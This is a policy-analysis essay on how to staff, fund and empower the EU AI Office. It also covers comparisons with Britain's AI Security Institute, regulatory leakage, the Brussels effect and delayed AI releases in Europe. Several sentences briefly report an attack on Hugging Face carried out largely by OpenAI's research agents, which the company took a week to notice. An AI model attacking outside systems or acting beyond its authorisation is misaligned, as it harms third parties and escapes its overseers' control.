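Suppose a regulator supervises eight developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the French company Mistral. At the Federal Reserve's ratio, it would need 120 to 160 people for the company teams. It would also need specialists that no single team could keep busy all year. Nine in each of five fields (test design, computer security, incident investigation, secure computing and law) would add 45 people.

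| Assumption | Company teams | Shared specialists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 developers, 20 people each | 160 | 45 | 205 |
| 8 developers, 15 people each | 120 | 45 | 165 |
| 8 developers, 8 people each | 64 | 45 | 109 |
| 5 developers, 15 people each | 75 | 45 | 120 |

The bank ratio may be too high for AI companies. The largest banks employ more than 200,000 people, while OpenAI and Anthropic each employ several thousand, so there are fewer managers to meet and fewer offices to visit. But bank supervisors already have agreed ways to measure risk, and AI supervisors would have to develop theirs as they went along. A team of eight seems close to the minimum, since it would have to cover testing, safeguards, security, internal use and legal work with one or two people on each.

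The European Commission's unit for the most capable models is much smaller than any of these estimates. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts it at 36 people. The Croatian outlet tportal, citing Politico, reports 37, and Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cites an estimate of about 35 by the AI researcher Théophile Touzet. Assigning all of them to individual developers would give each developer four or five people and leave no staff to share between developers.

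Some reports give higher figures. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes Henna Virkkunen's reply to Parliament that the AI safety unit had over 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds. AP described 38 people as an addition to the AI Office when enforcement began. AP probably misunderstood, because the whole office had more than 140 staff when Virkkunen replied and still had only about 145 in August, according to Dagens PS.

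Several people and groups have called for a much larger unit. Touzet thinks the work will probably require more than 150 people. In an open letter, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission for 160 people by 2030, according to the Czech site AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already called for at least 200 in the units for AI safety and compliance. These figures come from people who want stronger enforcement, but they are close to the estimate from the bank ratio.

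The unit would have to add about 36 people a year to grow from 36 to 160 by January 2030. If one in eight staff left each year, it would have to hire about 48 a year. The entire AI Office grew by only about 20 people between September 2025 and August 2026.

### Pay and hiring times

Low pay is part of the reason the EU AI Office struggles to hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, at least eight times the top of that range.

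Hiring also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, which shrinks an already small pool of specialists, and there is informal pressure to balance 27 nationalities. According to tportal, the safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, at the end of July 2026.

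Britain's AI Security Institute hired faster. It had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It can employ people of nearly all nationalities in many technical roles, and it pays more than most of the civil service. In 2025 it advertised technical posts at up to £145,000, or nearly $200,000. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that freedom from much of the usual bureaucracy let it work like a start-up inside government. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

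The UK institute started with £100 million, and the AI Office with €46.5 million for all its work. Congress gave the American institute that became CAISI up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year. The full amount would have paid ten specialists $1 million each and left nothing for computing.

A regulator of 160 people would still be cheap compared with the companies it supervised, even if it paid its best specialists what the industry pays:

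| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 110 staff at $120,000 | $13 million |
| 50 specialists at $1 million | $50 million |
| Computing for 40 large investigations at $400,000 | $16 million |
| Offices, secure systems and other overheads | $20 million |
| Total | $99 million |

The computing figure is based on each investigation using as much computing as METR and Redwood used to analyse the Hugging Face attack. Testing models from scratch could cost much more. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in $99 million about every eight hours at their third-quarter rate. Governments could raise that much, but it is harder for them to pay an official several times what a minister earns.

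A regulator can partly make up for low pay. Wills argues that it can offer people a chance to serve the public and make decisions that matter. That may attract some researchers who already have savings, or who distrust their employers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Politico that the Commission needs to offer secure contracts and direct lines of communication as well as competitive pay, according to tportal.

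### Substitutes for permanent staff

A regulator that cannot hire enough people can borrow them, buy their services or ask for advice. Some of these substitutes make it more dependent on the companies it oversees:

| Substitute | What it adds | Cost to independence |
|---|---|---|
| Secondment from a developer | Current inside knowledge within weeks | High, because the person will return to the company |
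| Secondment from a university or another government | Technical skill without a long recruitment | Usually low, unless a developer funds the person's research |
| Contractors | Rare skills for a single job | Moderate, because contractors may also want developers as clients |
| Special pay scale | Permanent specialists | Low, and it makes an industry job less tempting |
| Levy on developers | Money outside the yearly budget | Low if a law fixes the amount, higher if one company pays most of it |
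| Scientific panel | Outside expertise and warnings | Low if members have no ties to developers, though they have other jobs |

Contractors suit work with a clear end, such as building a new test. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety. But when a contract ends, the contractor takes away much of what it has learned, so the regulator needs at least a few permanent staff who can judge the work. Without them, it would depend on contractors as it had depended on developers.

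Congress lets several American financial regulators set salaries above normal government rates, and some also collect fees from the companies they supervise. Very few companies would pay an AI levy. If OpenAI and Anthropic paid in proportion to revenue, Anthropic would contribute about 63%, and the regulator would lose that income if Anthropic left the market. A law could prevent this by fixing the total and making the remaining developers or the government cover any shortfall.

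The European Commission has appointed 60 independent experts to its scientific panel for two-year terms. They advise on systemic risks, how to classify and evaluate models, and cross-border enforcement, according to The Brussels Times. The panel had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began. If each member worked two days a month, the panel would provide the working time of six or seven full-time staff. It can give useful second opinions, but it cannot replace a supervisory team that reads a developer's reports every week.

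Regulators can also get information cheaply through tips. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, a complaints tool, and a way for companies that build on general-purpose models to report suspected violations. A single employee could reveal a weakness that a small unit would otherwise take months to find. But these channels only work if someone inside or near the company notices the problem and risks reporting it.

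### The AI Office's first information requests

The AI Office used its new powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that cannot be right, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests by 26 August. A LinkedIn post by Virkkunen the following weekend, reported in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), may explain the later date.

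The Commission sent out two sets of questions. The first, about safety, asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of a model after its release. The second went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright.

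Virkkunen said in October that about ten companies with the most advanced models received the safety questions and about 20 received the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Euractiv had reported that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions alone. Virkkunen's numbers are probably more accurate, because the Commission's spokesman gave more than 30 as the total for both groups, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*.

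The Commission at first kept the recipients' names secret because these were "simple requests". In October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. She told reporters that competition was pressuring companies to sell products they had not tested enough. She also said that companies should not put a system on the market if they consider it very dangerous, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports.

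The Commission used some of the discretion that Wills describes. It did not write to every developer, because it had been in close contact with some of them for months. It also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work, which may influence developers before any court has decided what the law requires. This approach rewards cooperation, but secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the Commission treats developers equally.

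If a developer ignores a request, Euractiv reports, the Commission would first send another and could impose a fine only if that one failed too. By late November it had announced no fine or formal investigation. That is normal for the first months of a new law, but it means the requests have tested the office's ability to ask questions more than its ability to check answers. If it took four people a month to check one developer's answers properly, the ten sets of safety answers would occupy the whole unit for more than a month.

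The office also has less access to a developer's staff than Wills's supervisors would. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* said in 2025 that the original Act gave the Commission no direct power to interview people or inspect premises, except when it acted as a market surveillance authority. Amendments now allow both for some AI systems, including products a developer builds on its own model, according to Mondaq. The office could therefore question OpenAI's staff about ChatGPT, but it has a weaker right to question them about a research model that never became part of a product, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

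Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of that attack from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. A dedicated team in regular contact with OpenAI would have been more likely to hear about it earlier, although OpenAI took a week to realise what its agents had done.

### Skill without powers, and powers without staff

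Britain's evaluator has many specialists but no power to compel developers, while the EU's regulator has broad powers but few specialists. Either gap can leave many of a model's dangerous faults unfixed. Suppose the British institute finds 80% of the faults and the developer agrees to fix half of those, so 40% of all the faults are fixed. If the EU's unit finds only 30% but can make the developer fix nine out of ten of those, 27% are fixed.

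A body with both the British institute's skill and the EU's powers would get 72% of faults fixed. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why adding to a regulator's existing strength may bring little benefit. If the institute hired enough people to find 90% of faults, the share that developers fixed would rise only from 40% to 45%. The EU would gain far more from hiring staff than from raising fines.

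One argument for keeping the British institute weak is that developers share more with an evaluator that cannot punish them. If new powers made developers so guarded that the institute found 60% of faults instead of 80%, it would still deal with 54% of all faults. The powers would make things worse only if it found fewer than about 44%. That could happen if the law let the institute fine developers but gave it no right to see their models.

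The dispute over access to Mythos showed that regulators benefit from both skill and legal powers. The British institute's skill and good relations probably helped it get access months before the EU's cybersecurity agency did. But when Anthropic gave neither body a later version, only the EU could legally demand it.

The AI Office and the British institute could also share the work. A British evaluation could give the AI Office grounds to demand documents or a correction, if Britain's confidentiality agreements with developers allowed the institute to pass on its findings. Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety bodies (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The AI Office would still need staff who understood the British results well enough to defend a decision based on them in court.

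### Whether hiring can keep pace

AI companies change their models faster than governments recruit. A New York Times investigation based on more than 20 interviews, summarised in Uuk's newsletter, found one of the widest gaps ever between policymaking and a technology. Voss says the Commission's working methods do not suit such fast changes. The companies can also reassign staff more easily. In 2026 Anthropic planned to move more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, nearly three times the number in the EU's entire unit.

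The gap matters most if the regulator has to examine everything. Suppose eight developers each release four important models a year, and each review takes five people six weeks. The 32 reviews would need about 22 full-time staff, leaving 14 people in the EU's unit for other work. If developers released models twice as often, the reviews would need about 44 people, more than the unit has.

A regulator with 11 people could handle the faster pace if it fully examined only one model in four, choosing those that differed most from earlier models or had access to the most sensitive systems. It would then miss some dangers in models that looked routine. Random checks on a few of the others would reduce that risk, because developers could not know which models would be checked.

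AI tools may also help a small staff read more records, as they helped METR and Redwood, but the regulator would still need people to catch the tools' mistakes. It would have to keep the tools up to date and might have to buy them from the companies it supervised.

The law can reduce the burden on the regulator by making the developer prove that a model is safe enough. If the developer may launch when a review runs late, it gains by sending more material than the regulator can read. Requiring it to wait gives it a reason to provide clear evidence and to support a larger budget for reviewers. But a shortage of staff would then delay harmless models too, and developers would press for quick decisions.

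In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and committed the agency to review deadlines. Reviews became much faster. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. An AI regulator with the same kind of deadline would need the authority to pause a review when a developer's evidence was incomplete, and enough staff to avoid pausing every review.

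## When rules covering part of the world market move development abroad

The argument for a regulatory counterweight also assumes that companies do not cancel a rule's effect by moving development or sales abroad. No regulator covers the whole world market, so a developer that dislikes a rule can try to avoid it in ways that a purely local business can't. These responses differ, and some leave the rule working as intended, although opponents of AI regulation often describe them all as driving companies away.

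Suppose a country requires developers to test each new model for an extra three months. A developer could do the extra testing before launching anywhere, which would give foreign customers a safer model too. It could also make a separate version for that country, launch there later than elsewhere, not launch there at all (withdrawal), or move its laboratories abroad (relocation). Even if every developer stays and complies, some customers may switch to rivals that the rule doesn't cover. This is leakage, a shift of activity or market share from regulated to unregulated developers that cancels part of the rule's effect.

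Whether each of these responses can work depends on the type of rule. A territorial rule applies to activity in a territory or to companies based there. If Germany limited the size of training runs on German soil, a developer could train its models in Norway and still sell them in Germany. A market-access rule applies to anyone who sells in a territory, wherever they developed the product. If Germany barred the sale of any model trained without certain precautions, a developer that moved to Norway would still have to take those precautions or give up its German customers.

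| Response | Under a territorial rule | Under a market-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Relocation | Escapes the rule | Does not escape it while the company still sells there |
| Withdrawal | Does not escape it while the company still works there | Escapes the rule |
| Separate regional version | No help if the rule covers how the company works | Confines the cost to one market, if the company can divide the product |
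| Leakage | Foreign rivals can win customers everywhere, including in the regulated market | Rivals gain an advantage mainly outside the regulated market, because every seller inside it faces the same rule |

Most of the EU's duties on general-purpose models apply to any model put on the EU market, wherever it was developed. But EU copyright law applies to copying within the EU, so a developer might try to avoid it by training elsewhere. To prevent this, the AI Act's preamble calls for anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, wherever the training took place. Lawyers dispute how far a preamble can extend the law.

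### A model of the decision to stay

Under a market-access rule, a company that cares only about money stays if:

*regulated share of the market × world profit > cheapest way of complying*

A developer that stays in a regulated market complies worldwide when one version costs less than two. Profit from a market here means sales revenue minus the cost of serving customers, before shared expenses such as training. A developer that loses money overall, as OpenAI did in 2025, can still be worse off if it leaves a market, because its training bills would stay the same.

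Take a company with a world profit of $10 billion a year, 20% of it from the regulated market. Leaving that market would cost it $2 billion. The table gives its remaining profit, in billions of dollars, under three possible rules:

| Rule | Comply everywhere | Comply only in the regulated market | Leave the market | Most profitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | 9.9 | 9.7 | 8 | Comply everywhere |
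| Delay before launch | 8.5 | 9.7 | 8 | Launch later in the regulated market |
| Training restriction | 5 | Impossible | 8 | Leave |

The paperwork costs $0.1 billion, while maintaining separate versions would cost $0.3 billion, so the company follows the paperwork rule everywhere. The delay costs $1.5 billion if it applies to every customer and $0.3 billion if it applies only in the regulated market, so the company delays the launch there and launches on time elsewhere.

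The training restriction costs $5 billion, and the company cannot confine it to one region because it trains a single model for all its customers. Complying would cost more than the $2 billion the regulated market is worth, so the company leaves. It would stay only if that market provided more than 50% of its profit. If it could spend $1.5 billion to train a weaker model for that market, it would do that instead of leaving.

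A bigger market makes companies less willing to leave, but it doesn't necessarily make them delay a launch worldwide. The regional delay costs $0.3 billion because the company loses 15% of its $2 billion regional profit. If the regulated share rose to 40%, a regional delay would cost $0.6 billion, still much less than the $1.5 billion cost of a worldwide delay. The company would wait everywhere only if managing two launch dates were very expensive or the rule made separate dates impossible. A regulator that imposes a delay may therefore protect its residents from using a model too early, but not from people abroad who already have it.

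A company may gain by relocating when a rule applies only to work done in the regulated territory. Suppose the company is based there and could move its development abroad for the equivalent of $2 billion a year. If the training restriction covered only work done in the territory, the company would have $8 billion left if it moved and $5 billion if it stayed and complied, so it would move. If the restriction were a condition of sale, a company that moved and kept selling there would pay both costs and have $3 billion left.

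The model leaves out competition. A company that withdraws may lose its customers to a rival and struggle to win them back, so it may stay for a while at a loss. Competition also makes worldwide compliance less attractive, because a company that delays everywhere can lose customers in countries that did not require the delay.

### The Brussels effect

Strict rules in a large market sometimes spread without any treaty. Researchers first described this within the United States as the "California effect". Companies that wanted to sell in California had to meet its consumer and environmental standards, and often found it cheaper to make all their products that way. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that market forces alone could likewise turn EU rules into world standards.

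In a shorter version of the article, *Exporting Standards* (2014), Bradford gives five conditions:

1. The jurisdiction has a market that few companies can afford to leave.
2. It has the expertise to write rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
3. It wants stricter rules than other jurisdictions do.
4. It regulates something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers.
5. Companies cannot easily divide their products or conduct between markets.

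Whether a company stays in a regulated market depends on the market's size, and whether it follows that market's rules worldwide depends on how hard it is to treat the market separately. Bradford distinguishes three reasons why a company might not be able to do so. The first is legal. Two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, so when the EU blocked a $42 billion merger between General Electric and Honeywell in 2001, it stopped a deal that American authorities had already approved. The second is technical. Google could not easily isolate Europeans' data, so it changed its practices worldwide. The third is that separate production is possible but too expensive, which is why Dow Chemical made all its production conform to EU chemicals rules.

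Some companies could sell different versions of their products in different markets but prefer a single standard to protect their reputation. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford says some companies cannot risk letting customers outside Europe think that Europeans' interests matter more.

The effect does not occur when one of its conditions is missing. An EU rule on recycling cars and limiting toxic metals in them had little influence on American manufacturers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, but it did influence Japanese and Korean manufacturers, which sold many there. A strict minimum wage law in one country has little effect elsewhere because employers can pay different minimum wages in different countries.

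Foreign governments can also resist. From 2012 the EU required airlines to buy emission permits for entire flights to and from its airports. On a flight from San Francisco to London, only 9% of the emissions occurred in EU airspace, but the airline needed permits for all of them. Bradford presented this as a rule that airlines could not divide. But under pressure from the United States, China and other countries, the Commission announced in November 2012 that it would suspend the rule for intercontinental flights. The rule depended on the EU's willingness to enforce it, even though airlines had not found a way round it.

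Companies that already follow a strict foreign rule may want their own governments to adopt it, so that domestic rivals bear the same cost. Bradford calls this the de jure Brussels effect, as distinct from the de facto effect, in which companies voluntarily follow EU rules outside the EU. A frontier developer that has already paid for EU-style testing would have the same reason to support a similar American law.

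### Applying the idea to AI

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) is the most detailed application to AI. It examines the Commission's 2021 proposal, which did not yet include separate duties for general-purpose models. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to follow parts of the proposal worldwide, especially in medical devices, some systems for managing workers, and legal technology. They thought the same might happen with foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products depend on, if compliance required fundamental changes.

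Their main addition to Bradford's theory is the idea of a fork, the point at which two versions of an AI system have to diverge. A developer chooses a design, collects data, trains the model, adjusts it and then builds an interface. If a rule requires different training data, the developer needs an early fork and may have to train two models. A late fork in the interface is enough if the rule only requires a notice that the user is talking to a machine. Tesla, for example, used a software update to limit its driver-assistance system in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

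This reasoning suggests different responses to the various duties that a regulator might impose on a frontier developer:

| Duty | Can the developer confine it to one region? | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the model's weights from theft | No, if the same weights serve every region | Comply everywhere, or withdraw if the cost is too high |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Hardly, because the results describe the same model everywhere | Test once and use the results everywhere |
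| Wait before launching | Yes | Launch later in that region |
| Block certain answers | Yes, by checking where the customer is | Make a regional version |
| Exclude certain data from training | Only by training a second model | Comply everywhere if it is cheap, withdraw if it is not |

The security and testing duties are among the most important for preventing catastrophes and among the hardest for a developer to apply in only one region. That is encouraging for a regulator with a modest market share. But the developer will compare the full worldwide cost of these duties with its profit from that regulator's region, so an expensive duty of this kind is more likely to make it withdraw than an equally expensive one that it can confine to the region.

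Siegmann and Anderljung estimated the EU's share of the world AI market in three ways. European spending on AI in 2021 was about $17 billion of the $85 billion spent worldwide, or 20%, though this included some countries outside the EU. The Commission's estimate, based on software, was about 22%. The EU's share of world output suggested at least 15%. On recent International Monetary Fund figures, the EU's share of world output is about 14% after adjusting for price differences and 18% at market exchange rates.

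None of these figures measures a frontier developer's profit from Europe in 2026, and spending on all AI in 2021 is a poor guide to it. The difference between 14% and 22% could still matter, because if the delay costing $1.5 billion had to apply worldwide, the company in the model would accept it at a share of 20% but leave the market at 14%.

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, offers some evidence that digital companies extend EU rules to users outside Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 student thesis which found that 58% of popular websites gave American users two GDPR rights, to have their data deleted and to take it elsewhere. Many sites did not offer both, though, and letting Americans delete their data costs a company much less than holding back its best AI model.

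EU rules can also spread through contracts. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which compares four African countries, distinguishes direct legal duties from the demands of European customers. A European bank might ask a foreign supplier for audit rights or evidence of how it governs AI, even if the Act does not clearly apply to that supplier. Frontier developers have more bargaining power than most suppliers, so they may refuse such requests.

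### What keeps development in place

Companies can escape a territorial rule by relocating only if their work can move. Bradford points out that fears of companies moving to countries with lax pollution rules or low taxes have mostly not come true, although some have moved. Capital is easier to move than a factory, and a shipping company can change the flag on its ships without changing their routes. Similarly, a frontier AI developer can register a new head office abroad much faster than it can move its computers.

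The most advanced training runs need enormous numbers of specialised chips and hundreds of megawatts of power. A new site may wait years for a grid connection that large. US export controls also restrict where the most advanced chips can go. Researchers can move more easily, but they have families and may need visas, and many want to live near other employers in their field.

Existing spending commitments also discourage companies from moving abroad. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over about ten years, about 80% of it non-cancellable, according to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, a Common Dreams opinion article that opposes the offerings. The company would therefore owe about $41 billion a year whether or not it used the computers. If most of them are in the United States, leaving would be extremely expensive.

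But these contracts do not tie the researchers to the same place. A team in Zurich can train a model on computers in Texas. A rule based on where the computing happens is therefore harder to escape than one based on where the company is registered or its staff work. New investment is also easier to redirect than existing operations. Siegmann and Anderljung expect the cost of AI rules to affect where manufacturers build new plants more than it makes them move existing ones. A frontier developer's relocation might similarly begin with its next data centre and take years.

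Stable rules can even attract companies. *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026) describes an Austrian effort to bring leading AI laboratories to the EU after political decisions in Washington disrupted Anthropic and others. Toma asks whether regulation alone can replace American computing power, and the amount of money already committed suggests it cannot do so soon.

### Why American and European rules have different weaknesses

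Most frontier AI work takes place in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?*. An American rule can therefore bind development directly, while the EU has to influence most of it through access to European customers. Relocation is a minor threat to the EU's rules because Europe has little frontier development apart from Mistral's. The larger threat is that American companies will withhold their models from European customers.

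American developers would find it hard to give up their home market, but they might eventually move some work abroad if a US rule covered only work done in the United States. Such a rule would also let Chinese developers sell to Americans without following it. A US law could avoid both weaknesses by covering development in the United States and sales there, wherever the model was developed.

Rules about internal use, such as Amodei's proposed wait before developers use a new model to improve later ones, are harder to enforce by blocking sales, because there may be no product to block during the wait. Congress could impose the wait directly on companies in the United States. The EU could probably impose it on an American company only by making it a condition of later sales in Europe, and would have trouble checking that the company had complied.

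An American state has less control over relocation than the federal government does. A developer can leave California for Texas without giving up American chips, investors or customers, and its staff would not need visas. A developer is less able to escape a state law by moving if the law applies to anyone who offers a model to the state's residents.

Bradford sees an older difference between the American and EU systems. In recent decades, American regulators mostly targeted finance, where money can move abroad, while the EU regulated consumer markets and the environment. Frontier AI complicates this contrast because, although its consumers are as immobile as any others, a multinational business that buys AI can sometimes move the work to an office outside Europe and use a version that the developer doesn't sell in Europe.

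### Arbitrage and fragmentation

Companies can also break a rule and keep selling. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a game in which a government decides whether to regulate, and companies then decide whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or step up enforcement, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad. Companies can then comply or leave.

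Evasion changes the result for the most expensive rule in the model. If the company faces the $2.1 billion fine and 41% chance of punishment from the earlier illustrations, breaking the training restriction would cost it about $0.9 billion on average. That is less than the cost of complying or of leaving the market, so the company would stay and break the rule. It would still obey the other two rules, because complying with them costs less than the expected fine. A weak regulator may therefore get little compliance with a strict rule, even if its market looks large enough to impose one.

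Companies can also choose between regulators inside a single market. Under the GDPR, a company deals mainly with the authority in the EU country where it has its main European establishment. For many large technology companies, that country is Ireland. Lancieri and colleagues say that these companies captured the Irish regulator to prevent enforcement. A 2021 report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. The Irish regulator has since imposed large fines, including one of €1.2 billion on Meta in 2023. Under the AI Act, companies can't choose their regulator in this way for general-purpose models, because the European Commission enforces the rules for those models.

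Regulatory arbitrage means using differences between countries' rules to avoid the stricter ones. Governments can reduce it by applying their laws to more foreign conduct, but if many do so, developers face more requirements, which may conflict. Developers then have to build separate products for different countries or leave some of those markets. This fragmentation raises costs and can keep useful technology out of smaller markets. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) argues that competition between countries forces governments and companies to trade the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation.

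Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible outcomes: countries keep different rules and accept some arbitrage, countries agree on common rules, one powerful jurisdiction sets the standard for everyone, as in the Brussels effect, or countries insist on separate systems whatever the consequences. In mid-2025 they expected fragmentation in areas that governments considered strategic, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperation where it brought clear economic benefits. They thought a Brussels effect for AI was unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because the Trump administration was presenting the United States as lightly regulated.

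Part of that argument is dated now that Congress is considering its own rules for frontier models. If a federal law passed, American and European requirements might become similar enough for one set of tests to satisfy both. But the administration's hostility to foreign technology rules is still a reason to expect conflict over who enforces them.

### When leakage cancels the benefit

Leakage can happen even when every regulated company obeys the rule. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, reports that cheaper Chinese open-weight models are reducing the commercial advantage of large American developers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. A regulator can stop a company from selling such a model as a service, but it cannot easily recall copies already downloaded.

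The damage from leakage depends on how many customers switch to unregulated products and how dangerous those products are. Suppose regulated developers serve the whole market and cause 100 units of expected harm a year, and a rule halves the harm per customer. Without leakage, harm falls to 50. If a quarter of customers switch to an unregulated rival that is as dangerous as the original products, harm falls only to 62.5. If the rival is twice as dangerous, harm falls only to 87.5, and the rule would increase total harm if more than a third of customers switched.

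A rival some way behind the leaders may cause less harm because its models can do less, or more harm because they have weaker safeguards. Developers also have a commercial interest in exaggerating leakage when they oppose a rule, and in stressing the danger of cheaper rivals when they support one. A regulator would therefore need its own estimate of how many customers had switched, and its own tests of the models they were using.

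### Remedies and their limits

Turning a territorial rule into a market-access rule removes most of the reward for relocating and protects local developers from unregulated foreign competition at home. A market-access rule works best when leaving the market would cost companies more than complying. It can also cover how a company develops its models abroad, as the airline rule covered emissions outside Europe. But the more foreign conduct the rule covers, the harder it is for the regulator to check compliance and the more likely other governments are to object.

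Mutual recognition means one country accepts another's assessment of a product. Siegmann and Anderljung note that New Zealand has written the EU's CE safety mark into its own rules, which lets it accept marked products without further checks. This arrangement could help small countries most. Suppose a company earns 20% of its $10 billion profit in one market and 10% in another, and each requires its own $1.2 billion assessment. The company would pay for the assessment in the larger market and leave the smaller one, which is worth only $1 billion. If the smaller market accepted the larger one's assessment, the company would stay in both.

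Companies may take their models to the most lenient assessor. Countries can reduce this risk by agreeing on minimum standards and keeping the right to repeat a test, but they would also have to share confidential results. Competition authorities managed a looser form of cooperation on mergers because a single country's refusal could block a large international deal. Lancieri and colleagues say that industrial policy is now weakening that cooperation.

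Countries can pool their market shares by adopting the same rule. The training restriction in the model requires a share above 50%, which the EU cannot provide alone. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2020 estimate that the EU and the United States accounted for more than half of AI spending, so together they might be enough. Without the United States, a group of the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia would have only about 30% of world output. If its share of profit were similar, the company would accept a rule costing up to $3 billion but would still leave to avoid the $5 billion restriction.

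Amodei's call for common safety standards among democracies would create something like this club. Lancieri also expects countries with similar interests to try to harmonise their rules, but warns that the high stakes push them towards isolation. Each member has a reason to cheat, because a country that quietly relaxes its rules could attract investment while the others still bear the burden of being careful. Countries would be especially tempted to exempt their own developers.

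Trade conditions can make it costly for countries to stay outside a regulatory agreement. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed that countries with strong climate policies form a club and put a uniform tariff on imports from countries without such policies. In his model, clubs that didn't penalize outsiders were stable only if they required very little of their members. The EU now has a narrower measure, a carbon charge on imports of steel, cement and some other goods. A border charge would be harder to apply to AI because there is no agreed way to measure a foreign model's risk, and a downloaded model may never pass through customs.

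Chips are easier to control because they are physical goods and few companies can make the most advanced ones. A club that included the United States and the main chip-making countries could supply advanced chips only to developers that accepted its safety rules. This would reach companies that sell nothing in the club's markets, but it would also encourage them to find other suppliers, and China is already building its own chip industry. The United States can also use its control over chip exports to oppose regulation. Trump has threatened to limit those exports over foreign digital rules, so European officials may hesitate to enforce a rule even when no developer would leave because of it.

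## What AI companies have done when rules differed between countries

Frontier developers have sometimes launched products late in Europe, or not at all, while still selling others there. The most systematic evidence is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers recorded which releases reached the EU or the UK later than the US, or never, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

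| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that came late or never came | 11% | 7% |
| The same, for Meta alone | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay in getting the model that ranked highest at the time | 71 days, for the web app of Claude 3 Opus | None |

Even the 71-day delay was only partial, because European businesses could build products on Claude 3 Opus from the same day as American ones.

GovAI found 68 cases of delay or non-release and tentatively attributes 56 of them (82%) mainly to regulation. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The total seems to count a model twice if it was affected in both places, since 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 68. If regulation also explains 82% of the EU cases, it delayed or blocked about 9% of releases there.

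The main obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. It caused more problems for models that handle images, audio or live video than for text models. The UK kept most of the EU's data protection law after Brexit but had fewer delays than the EU. GovAI attributes this to the EU's tougher enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. A regulator may therefore be able to prevent some delays by explaining a rule sooner, without weakening it.

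Delays became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies withheld or delayed a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests that the companies had become more commercial, with better compliance departments and more to gain from selling everywhere, and that regulators had clarified the law.

### What the study cannot show about the AI Act

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any delay. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so the data cover only ten months of them, all before the Commission could enforce them. A company has little reason to hold back a model over a duty that nobody can yet enforce. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reports that GovAI's researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later.

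The study also has not been formally peer reviewed. Its public sources include companies' own explanations, and a company may blame a regulator rather than admit that its product wasn't ready. The study gives a minor update the same weight as a flagship model, and it doesn't measure whether Europeans gained anything from waiting, such as better privacy protection.

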